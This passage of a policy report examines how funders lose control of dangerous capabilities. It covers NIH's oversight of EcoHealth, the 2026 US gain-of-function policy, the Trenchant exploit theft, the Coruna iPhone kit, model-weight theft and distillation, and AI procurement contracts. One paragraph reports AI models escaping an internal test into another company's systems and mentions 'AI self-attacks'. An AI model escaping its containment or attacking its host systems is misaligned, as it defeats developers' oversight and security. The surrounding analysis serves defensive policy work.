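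The audit did not investigate the origin of COVID-19, and none of this settles the question. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either of the reported experiments had any connection with the pandemic. *Federal Research* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, records NIH's reasoning that the bat viruses in the experiments were too distant genetically to have been the source. That conclusion applies only to the viruses that EcoHealth reported, not to work at the institute that NIH never saw.

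### Slow and uneven sanctions

NIH terminated the bat virus grant "for convenience" on 24 April 2020. This was not a valid reason under federal rules, and NIH did not tell EcoHealth that it could appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway. In July NIH reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter. NIH also gave EcoHealth two new awards that year, together worth $4.2 million, but did not place them under special conditions until 2022, when it did so because of EcoHealth's record. GAO found that NIH revived the original grant in April 2023, after removing the Wuhan institute from the project.

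HHS imposed the heavier penalties. In September 2023 it debarred the Wuhan institute, making it ineligible for federal funding. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) includes the inspector general's audit among the supporting documents. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) then excluded the organisation for five years. By then, more than five years had passed since the missing report was due. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) attributes the decision, which also covered EcoHealth's former president, to evidence from a congressional investigation. The committee has an interest in claiming credit, but political attention probably did matter, and most grants never receive any.

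### Payments below the first tier

NIH knew that the Wuhan institute was working on its grant, but with other federal money it is hard even to find out who received it. GAO tried to trace all US research funding from 2014 to 2021 to three Chinese institutions: the Wuhan Institute of Virology, Wuhan University and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. It searched the federal spending databases, asked the Treasury to check its payment systems for direct awards, and interviewed the US organisations involved.

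GAO found one direct grant, of $200,000 to Wuhan University, and seven subawards. The three institutions received about $2.2 million under these awards. The Wuhan institute received $1.4 million of this, including $598,611 from NIH through EcoHealth. The other $815,109 passed from the US Agency for International Development to the University of California, Davis, then to EcoHealth, and then to the institute. GAO learned of this second route only because EcoHealth mentioned it in an interview.

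No rule had required anyone to enter that payment in the public database. Recipients must report their own subawards of $30,000 or more, but subrecipients don't have to report what they pay to others. Recipients with a gross income below $300,000 are exempt, and agencies don't have to certify that the entries are correct. EcoHealth did not file even the required entries until NIH told it to in July 2020, so before then neither of its payments to Wuhan appeared in the database.

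Recipients can also be hard to identify by name. The two subawards to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences went to a subunit called the Beijing Institute of Microbiology and Epidemiology, and GAO had to use addresses and other sources to link the institute to the academy. GAO warned that its list might still be incomplete.

GAO recommended that NIH look for improvements it could make without new legal powers, such as wider use of special conditions, stricter vetting and help from diplomats. NIH officials said they had never asked the State Department to help obtain the notebooks.

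A dollar threshold for reporting would work especially badly for AI. A university could give a small company a model's weights and pay it $20,000 to test the model. The payment would fall below the threshold, but the company would have the model's full capabilities. Funders of AI would do better to require a report whenever another organisation gets access to the weights, at any tier and whatever the payment. They would also want direct contact with each of those organisations, because warnings get lost as they pass through intermediaries.

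### The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology

On 20 July 2026, the US government replaced its 2024 policy on funding dangerous biological research. The old policy covered dual-use research, meaning work that could do serious harm as well as good. Institutions reviewed certain experiments on listed pathogens and toxins, and the riskiest work on potential pandemic pathogens also needed the funding department's approval. The new Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) starts from what an experiment could produce instead of from a list.

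The central term, *dangerous gain-of-function research*, covers projects that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species or tissues it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

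| Federally funded research | Status under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after independent review |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |

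An application goes through several hands:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project meets either gain-of-function definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may do so, the scientist and a review body inside the institution analyse the risks and benefits. The body needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. The institution also attests that it has evaluated every life-science proposal it submits.
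4. The funding agency checks the attestations. If it wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, it obtains a full risk assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and sends them to a single review body for the whole government.
5. That body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides. Emergencies and urgent national security projects can get a review within 30 days.
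6. During the work, the institution's own body checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline removes one of the ambiguities in the EcoHealth case, and the ban on countries of concern would presumably rule out a new grant with a partner in Wuhan. But the scientists applying for funding still make the first judgement about whether their project is harmless. Under the framework that applied to EcoHealth after 2017, NIH staff decided which projects to refer to HHS for review. They were instructed to "err on the side of inclusion", but referred none of the three awards. The new government-wide body can audit up to 25% of scientists' attestations that their projects are harmless, but it doesn't have to audit any.

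Those audits could deter lying. If the body checked the full 25% and caught every false attestation, a laboratory would lose on average by lying whenever the penalty was more than four times the gain. For most universities, the maximum penalty would far exceed that threshold: they would lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also directs agencies to make compliance a condition of payment in every award, so a false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. An institution may be held responsible for a violation by one of its scientists.

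Severe penalties do less to prevent honest mistakes, and they may encourage a laboratory not to look for dangers. Scientists face the same five-year ban if they fail to recognise and report an unexpected danger, but they can avoid having an alarming result to report by never measuring how well an altered virus grows. The annual checks would therefore need to cover which measurements the laboratory took as well as what it found.

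Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the government-wide review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review bodies, and the new award terms are due by the same date. Federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research remains suspended under an earlier executive order until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews can begin.

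### The case for and against the ban

The government's main reason for the ban is that some experiments carry risks that their benefits can't justify, wherever they take place. Its reason for the foreign restrictions is that research abroad should meet American safety standards, which a US agency can't easily enforce in another country. The EcoHealth case is good evidence for the second argument but weaker evidence for the first, since nobody has established that the disputed experiment was dangerous.

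Many virologists have opposed broad restrictions since the 2014 pause. They alter viruses to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to test vaccines and drugs in advance, so stopping the work would also lead to more deaths if a pandemic arrives. NIH accepted part of this argument when it applied the 2017 framework. It called such research inherently risky but, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, also saw a high risk in being unprepared without it.

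Critics also complain that the definitions in such rules are vague. For example, one of the seven outcomes is a change in the range of species that a virus infects, but scientists routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test treatments. The policy offers some protection because it applies only where the consequences could be serious, does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and has a footnote that allows reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to such products. That footnote is hard to square with the claim that some research is unacceptable in any circumstance. It also leaves much to judgement, and a university that could lose five years of funding will probably be cautious and drop some harmless projects.

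The policy is much more permissive on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the purpose is to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. A laboratory with a federal grant could therefore train a model to design dangerous mutations and publish the weights without a gain-of-function review. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, which may lead to rules later. The exemption spares a large amount of harmless modelling, but it delays control until the laboratory stage, where the policy covers only people who apply for federal money or work at institutions that receive it.

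### What AI grants require

The biology rules mostly leave AI alone, and Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, found that AI grants rarely have conditions of their own. A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, in which an agency announces a grant, explains how it will judge applicants and lists any restrictions. The researchers collected 40,514 of these notices, published between 2009 and 2024 on the government's grants website, and searched them for 13 terms such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". They read the 633 matches, discarded passing references and were left with 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged its use.

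Nine of the 407, about 2%, set explicit conditions on AI. One asked applicants to name the staff responsible for AI work. Another, from 2018, required the delivery of prototype tools for combating human trafficking so that a third party could audit them. A Library of Congress programme banned generative AI from the teaching materials it paid for. None of the conditions the paper describes covers the security of model weights or testing for dangerous abilities.

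The 2% figure needs careful interpretation because most of these grants had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. They included 108 that paid for education and training and another 109 that merely suggested AI as a useful tool. Only 184 paid for AI tools or AI research. The study also lacks data on the funders most likely to pay for risky work. It leaves out defence and intelligence agencies, and the National Science Foundation and NIH are missing, probably because they publish their notices elsewhere. However, Bateyko and Levy found the same gap in White House policy. The White House budget office exempted grants from its 2024 rules on managing AI risk, and the 2025 replacement does not cover them either.

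An agency can rarely add new rules once funding has begun, so it usually has to include any conditions it wants in the notice. For example, the US housing department ran a programme that bought security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Some local officials used the cameras for facial recognition and to collect evidence for evicting tenants. Members of Congress asked the department to intervene, but the grant terms had not forbidden these uses, so the department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants.

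The EcoHealth grant shows two ways around this difficulty. NIH paid for the work in yearly instalments, each with its own award notice. It added the condition on virus growth in the 2016 notice and tightened it in the 2018 notice. Federal rules also let an agency impose extra conditions on a recipient with a record of breaking existing ones, as NIH did in 2022. An AI funder that pays for three years of work in advance gives up the chance to change the conditions each year. A funder can impose extra conditions for past violations only after it discovers that something has gone wrong.

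### Review before the money goes out

A funder has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is a good time to require an independent review. For an AI project, reviewers could ask what the model is for, which dangerous abilities it might acquire, who will hold the weights and which subrecipients will have access. They could then recommend conditions or advise against funding. The July 2026 policy already provides a procedure that funders could use. Its award terms also cover contracts and other transaction agreements, so the method isn't limited to grants.

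Lack of expertise is an obstacle to review. Bateyko and Levy describe a State Department programme that turned away AI projects partly because it had nobody qualified to evaluate them. One review body for the whole government would make better use of scarce experts than a panel at every agency. It would also help if someone other than the funding agencies chose the members. The biology policy leaves it to the agencies that want to fund the research to create its "independent" body.

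A single review at the start will also miss a lot, since the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The funder could instead review the project before each major step, such as a large training run or the release of the weights, and withhold part of the money until the project passes. But three 90-day reviews would add nine months, and a developer with other sources of money might use those instead. Quick reviews for routine steps would reduce the delay, but someone would have to decide which steps are routine.

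A review body inside the developer's own institution can act faster and see the work as it happens. The biology policy has such bodies analyse and monitor risk, but makes the lead scientist responsible for stopping a dangerous experiment. For AI, the internal body would be more useful if it had a veto, including the power to halt a training run or block a release. It would still belong to an organisation that gets paid only if the project continues. A funder could reduce this conflict of interest by barring project managers from dismissing the body's members, and by requiring the body to report every veto, and every attempt to overrule one, directly to the funder.

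### Where the biological model breaks down for AI

Biologists disagree about exactly which research is dangerous, but they can list seven outcomes to avoid. AI has no agreed list of this kind. A ban on models that find software flaws would also stop the energy ministry in the earlier example from protecting its power stations. So while the biology policy can prohibit an experiment outright, an AI rule would probably have to regulate access and security.

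The attestation is also a poor fit for large general-purpose models. It requires a scientist to say beforehand what a project might produce, and the policy's test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. Experts can answer that fairly clearly for an experiment on one virus. For a general-purpose model, they could reasonably expect some dangerous ability to appear without being able to say which. Depending on how strictly the test is read, either every such model would go to review or almost none would.

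Thresholds like the one in the EcoHealth grant look more promising because they are triggered by results. A developer might have to stop and notify the funder if its model passes a certain test of hacking ability. But scores on such tests depend heavily on the tools and instructions that the testers give the model, so they would lead to disputes like the one over how to measure virus growth. The award would have to specify the test, the tools, the schedule and who runs the test. It would also have to cover abilities that no existing test measures, perhaps by requiring the developer to report any unexpected results.

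The greatest weakness is that much AI development involves no grant. The biology policy is effective because universities depend on federal money, but the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work. The policy does reach some private funding, since an institution that accepts any federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science research, whoever pays for it. A similar term in AI awards could cover a company's other models. It would probably work on a university laboratory, but a large AI company gets most of its money from investors and customers, so it could turn down the award and build the model anyway if the term were too burdensome.

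## How capabilities leave the contractor that built them

NIH lost track of work at the end of a chain of subawards, in a laboratory on another continent. A funder can also lose a capability from a nearby contractor that works under strict security rules. In the best-documented case, the manager in charge at a US defence contractor with offices in Washington stole the capability.

### The theft at Trenchant

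Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris, writes exploits, which are code that uses software flaws to break into devices. It sells them only to the US government and close allies. In October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian and Trenchant's former general manager, pleaded guilty to stealing its trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* reports that he sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

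The thefts lasted from April 2022 to August 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams's contracts promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, cites the court's statement of the offence, which says the broker paid a first instalment after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. The broker could buy safely on these terms because an exploit is easy to test, but the governments that relied on Trenchant to keep the same tools secret had no comparable way to check that it was doing so.

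The loss is harder to measure than the payments. Prosecutors put it at $35 million, a figure that began as Williams's own estimate for two of the eight tools. Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court their evidence of damage under seal. The judge eventually ordered Williams to pay them $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in restitution already agreed, Zero Day reported. These sums measure lost business but leave out the harm to intelligence agencies, which Williams acknowledged, and to anyone whose phone or computer the buyers broke into.

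In February 2026 the court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. On the same day the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first use of a US law that allows sanctions for stealing American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any property the broker has under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the broker. They may deter some of its partners, but they can't recover the tools, which the Treasury believes Operation Zero had already resold to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had seen a sign of resale himself when he recognised code he had sold to the Russians in the hands of a South Korean broker. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

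### What a trusted insider got past

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. That is a strong defence against outsiders, but Williams had permission to use the network. His lawyer told the court that he had access to all of the company's products.

His background would have reassured most employers, because he had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the US National Security Agency (NSA). His spending would not necessarily have exposed him. He spent more than $715,000 on luxury holidays over about three years, but he earned over $2.25 million at Trenchant while the thefts went on.

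The company's own inquiry failed because Williams supervised the investigator. Trenchant opened the inquiry after learning from the FBI in October 2024 that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. One of Williams's subordinates lost his job over the leak, and prosecutors say Williams let him take the blame.

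An inspector who reports to the culprit has almost no chance of finding the lapse, however thorough the procedure looks. The FBI's investigation succeeded where the company's had not, and one obvious difference is that Williams had no authority over the FBI. The FBI still took about ten months. In June 2025, days before an FBI interview, Williams signed a contract to sell another tool for $500,000. He confessed that August, when agents confronted him with the evidence.

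Prosecutors treated the contractor as the victim. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that the criminal case accuses neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing. That is fair under criminal law, but a funder still has to ask why one person could access every product and then supervise the investigation into the theft.

After the Trenchant case, some activists questioned whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, disagrees. The NSA wants exploits it can use quietly for years, the FBI needs methods it can defend in court, and many smaller agencies can't build their own. Uren expects governments to tighten personnel security instead. Agencies lose tools too. Thieves took EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, from the NSA,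 and others used it in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. The Trenchant case is therefore weak evidence that contractors leak more than governments do, though it is much better evidence of how much one trusted person can take.

### Coruna's three known users

The public record doesn't show where Williams's tools ended up. Coruna, a toolkit for hacking iPhones, has a better-documented history, though its origin is uncertain.

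Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the kit through 2025. In February, Google's researchers captured parts of it in use by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites and used it against selected visitors. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was using it on a large number of fake financial websites against any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone. The criminals had added their own software for stealing cryptocurrency. Google learned the kit's name from one of their copies, which still contained the original developers' internal labels.

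The complete kit held 23 exploits, with notes in native-level English. Google did not say who wrote the kit. It said how the kit had spread was "unclear", but suggested there is an active second-hand market in such tools.

Others have gone further on the question of Coruna's origin. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies*, cites two former L3Harris employees who said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. L3Harris did not respond. The security company iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states flatly that the United States built the kit, but Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole calling an American origin "a good bet, though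 certainly not a sure bet".

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna with the software behind Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected Kaspersky employees' iPhones. It concluded that the same author wrote the core exploits in both and had kept developing them. Kaspersky did not name a country or company. Russian officials had blamed the NSA for Triangulation, but the match in code doesn't establish who the author was.

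An American origin therefore looks likely, and Trenchant's involvement plausible. The evidence that Williams sold Coruna is weaker, and Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) describes the reporting on how the US lost control of the kit as speculation. The dates fit, since the newest parts of the kit date from late 2023, when Williams was selling, and a Russian group later used it. But the public court papers don't identify the tools he stole. It is also unclear how a surveillance company's customer had the kit before the Russian group did. Operation Zero might have sold it to both, or there might have been a second, unreported leak.

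The change in victims may matter more to a funder than the route Coruna took. If the kit did begin as a government tool, its makers meant it for a few chosen targets. Within a year of Google first seeing it, criminals were using it on anyone they could reach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second set of iPhone exploits that has passed among several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers since November 2025.

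### Stealing the weights

A thief who wants an AI capability can steal the weights, much as Williams took code. The best-known leaks so far have involved people who received the weights legitimately. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither model was especially dangerous, but both cases suggest that a funder should worry about every organisation that holds a copy, including those that only test or adapt the model.

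People in the field expect much more determined thieves, including states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. The report argues that laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. The ranking is based on opinions rather than measurements, and the report discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. But Irregular would profit less directly from deterring theft than from most of the other recommendations, so the top ranking is fairly credible.

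Deterrence works only if the victim notices the theft and can identify the thief. In the Trenchant case, a stolen tool turned up with a broker. A state that steals a model could run it privately for years without giving any such sign.

At an AI developer, the model itself can also be an insider threat, which Trenchant did not face. Gekker and colleagues' priorities include studying "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the computers that run it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one of the 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that can defeat the barriers around a test may also defeat some of the barriers around its weights, although breaking into another company is not the same as copying its own weights there. A developer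 therefore can't rely on isolation alone.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can reproduce much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model to give similar answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. An outsider needs only an account to do this, so hosted access protects the weights but does not prevent distillation.

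Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3, two senior US officials called the distillation of American models stealing, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

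Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Transformer cautioned that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own work.

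What a funder should protect depends on how much of rivals' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, a developer that guards its weights closely but sells access to almost anyone is protecting very little. If only a small part does, rivals would have developed the capabilities anyway, and strict limits on who can buy access would mostly hurt customers.

Dangerous abilities may be somewhat harder to copy through distillation than general ones, because a host that refuses to write working exploits also withholds those answers as training material. However, a model trained on harmless programming answers may still get better at finding security flaws, and its developer can choose not to copy the refusals. A funder has the best chance of preventing distillation when it pays for a model with only a few hundred known users, because the host can limit each user's questions and investigate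 anyone who sends them in bulk. These safeguards don't work for a model with millions of customers, since an imitator can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

### When the funder wants the capability released

Sometimes a capability leaves its contractor because the funder wants it published, not because anyone steals it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. The average task cost about $152. Four of the teams released their systems immediately as open-source software,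 and the other three were to follow.

There is a good defensive case for publishing the tools. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that hospitals and power companies depend on, and they can't pay a specialist to examine it. At $152 a task, many organisations could afford to have it checked regularly. Publication also lets other engineers build on the tools and find mistakes in them, and it lets the taxpayers who funded the work use it.

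Attackers can also use these systems by skipping the repairs. The risk from DARPA's release was reduced because the systems relied mainly on commercial language models that stayed on the companies' computers. The teams published the instructions and supporting software, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still refuse to serve a suspicious user. That protection is weakening because anyone can now connect the published software to an open-weight model that no company controls, and better models will make the system more capable. A funder reviewing such a release should test the software with both the model the developers used and the strongest model likely to be available in a year or two.

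Other governments have paid for the models themselves. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training code and a detailed account of its data. A research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. These projects give universities and small countries a model that no foreign company can withdraw. Openness also lets outsiders search the weights and training data for hidden behaviour, though nobody can yet do this reliably. These arguments have considerable support. Hiscott and Hendrycks note a 2026 open letter on the importance of open-weight models.

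Apertus and Falcon trailed the best commercial models when they appeared, so releasing them gave attackers little new capability. The case for release weakens as a model approaches or passes the most capable one already available to download. Transformer warns that Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights could spread dangerous abilities to groups that could never have built such models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. By that estimate, a government that published a leading hacking model today would give attackers its abilities about half a year sooner than they would otherwise get them.

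Even if the danger is coming anyway, as supporters of release can fairly argue, defenders could use the model during that half year to find and repair software flaws before attackers have it. A funder could therefore give the model first to the people who maintain important software, and publish it once open models have caught up. Such a delay helps more against hacking than against biological attacks, because software makers can often distribute a repair within weeks, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and manufacture. A model that designs dangerous viruses may never be safe to publish.

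### After a loss

When an exploit gets out, the maker of the software can repair the flaw. Apple closed the Coruna kit's newest way into the iPhone in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, so every phone with current software was safe from it. But the Chinese criminals were still finding victims almost two years after the repair, because many people don't update their phones. Google also warns that the groups involved have now learned advanced techniques that they can combine with new flaws.

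A developer can't disable or alter a stolen copy of its model, and updating the original only makes the stolen copy slightly out of date. The funder's remaining options depend on the capability.

| What got out | What can still reduce the harm | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit for a known flaw | The software's maker repairs the flaw | Attacks on devices without the update, and techniques that others have learned |
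| The weights of a model, stolen or published | Defenders use the original model to find and repair flaws first, and cloud companies refuse to run the copy | The existence of the copies |
| A model's abilities, through its answers | The host closes the accounts, and governments impose sanctions | What the imitator's model has already learned |

The second row contains the most useful option. After a theft, the funder still has its own copy and can run it against the software the thief is most likely to attack. The funder may have an advantage over the thief because it can work openly with the software makers. This helps only if the funder knows about the theft, and it does little against a model that designs weapons.

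If an agency tells a software maker such as Apple about a lost exploit, the agency can't use the exploit it paid for once the maker repairs the flaw. The agency may therefore keep quiet and hope the thief won't use the exploit widely, which leaves the public at risk. A funder of AI loses much less by giving a warning, because its model still works afterwards. But both the funder and the developer may still stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

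### Limiting what one person can take

Because a lost model can't be recalled, preventing the loss matters more for AI than for exploits. The Trenchant case suggests dividing the work so that each person can access only what the job requires. A general manager may need to know what every product does, but rarely needs to copy its code. Under such a rule, Williams might still have stolen something, but probably not eight components from across the company.

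A model is harder to compartmentalize, because one file of weights contains all of its abilities. A developer can instead separate permission to use the model from permission to copy it. Most engineers can run experiments without handling the weights directly, and the few who must move the file could be required to get a second person's approval. That person should not be a subordinate, who might find it hard to refuse.

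The size of a model's weights makes copying them easier to limit. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the computers that hold them can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. Copying all the weights would then take 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Ten gigabytes is close to two billion words of text, so the limit would hardly affect a research model, but it could cripple a service that sends answers to millions of people. The limit would not delay the copying of an exploit, which is far smaller, or stop someone with physical access to the disks.

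Hardware could add further protection. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' report ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it, so even the computer's administrator can't read it. The experts ranked a tamper-resistant module for holding model weights eighth. The report lists this module as still to be developed, so funders can't rely on it yet, but a large funder could help pay for its development.

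Tracing can identify who was responsible for a copy, although it doesn't prevent copying. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights and keep a record of who has which. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried a watermark of this kind. Tracing also lowers the penalty needed to make a developer careful. A skilled thief will try to remove the marks, as Williams did when he removed anything in his code that pointed to him or his employer. Further training might also erase a mark in a model, so a developer should also log every time someone reads the file.

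None of these measures helps if the developer doesn't report a loss. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Developers should have to report a loss as soon as they suspect one, because proof may take years to emerge. The report should go straight to the funder, and whoever investigates should have no ties to anyone who could have taken the weights, including senior managers. Trenchant gave the FBI its findings within about a month, but they were wrong because the thief had overseen the investigation, so a deadline alone would have changed little.

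A developer that fears losing its contract has a reason to hide a leak. A funder could therefore penalise late reports heavily and treat prompt ones leniently, though a developer with very poor security should still face some consequences even if it reports promptly. The funder also has to decide in advance whom it will warn about a leak. Other laboratories that use the same security systems need to know quickly, as do the makers of the software the model is best at attacking.

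## What government contracts can and cannot control

A conscientious developer may log every copy of its weights and report a theft at once, but a funder that wants to be sure of this has to require it, which a government usually does by contract. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States now relies on contracts for much more than this, because the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals with individual companies instead of statutes. These deals bind only the parties that sign them, and what each side can demand depends on how the government makes the purchase.

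### Five ways to buy a model

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, describes the most common routes.

| Route | Where the terms come from | What an agency can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The seller's standard terms | Little that other customers don't get; audits or notice of model changes are extras that the seller may refuse or charge for |
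| Add-on to existing software | The licence the agency already has | Usually nothing specific to AI, unless the agency reopens the whole licence |
| Supplier schedule | A master agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for many agencies | Whatever GSA obtained; an agency placing an order can rarely change it |
| Negotiated contract | Terms written for this purchase | Audits, test results, notice of changes, limits on reuse and duties for subcontractors |
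| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides agree | The same list, but none of it comes by default |

The commercial purchase is the most common type of government contract. Its terms normally include the seller's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Companies have therefore long restricted how the government uses their products, and it is not unusual for an AI company to do so.

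A negotiated contract is the natural choice for a dangerous capability, but agencies often avoid it because it is slow and takes a lot of work. The Pentagon instead used other transaction agreements for its $200 million awards in 2025. These agreements can include every protection a negotiated contract can, but if the government's negotiator forgets to ask for an audit, no standard clause provides for one.

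Tillipman's longer article, *Buying Blind*, argues that the government buys AI in ways that limit its power to protect itself. The commercial terms that make it hard for a company to enforce limits on use also make it hard for an agency to get audit rights, protection for its data, or a way to change suppliers. This seems right for a model that can break into computer networks. It matters much less for an office that wants help writing letters, and commercial terms save that office time and money, but the office may be buying the same model.

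The pace of AI development is a serious argument for buying quickly. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, contrasts AI products, which companies update within weeks or months, with the F-35 fighter, which took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to reach its first deliveries. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum goes further and treats testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) warns that the department is making this change while retirements, buyouts and staff cuts shrink its purchasing workforce. Even a contracting route that allows strict terms is of little use without staff who have the time and knowledge to negotiate them.

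### Rights inside another company's platform

An agency has weaker rights over a model when the model is part of another company's product. A party can normally enforce only the contracts it has signed, so the Pentagon's right to audit Palantir doesn't automatically extend to the developer whose model Palantir supplies. For that, the Pentagon needs a *flow-down clause*, a term that the contractor must also impose on its subcontractors.

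A long-standing Pentagon cybersecurity clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects certain defence information, and requires them to put the same duty into subcontracts that involve such information. But the clause doesn't apply to purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf commercial products, and the weights of a model trained for the general market may not count as defence information.

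The limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude were also in a contract between other parties. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Tillipman notes that in such an arrangement, the developer's agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model, because the integrator has a separate commercial agreement with the developer.

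Information can also get distorted as it passes between organizations. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude in a military operation, and the Pentagon took the comment as a challenge to the operation. The court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the incident still became part of the case against the company.

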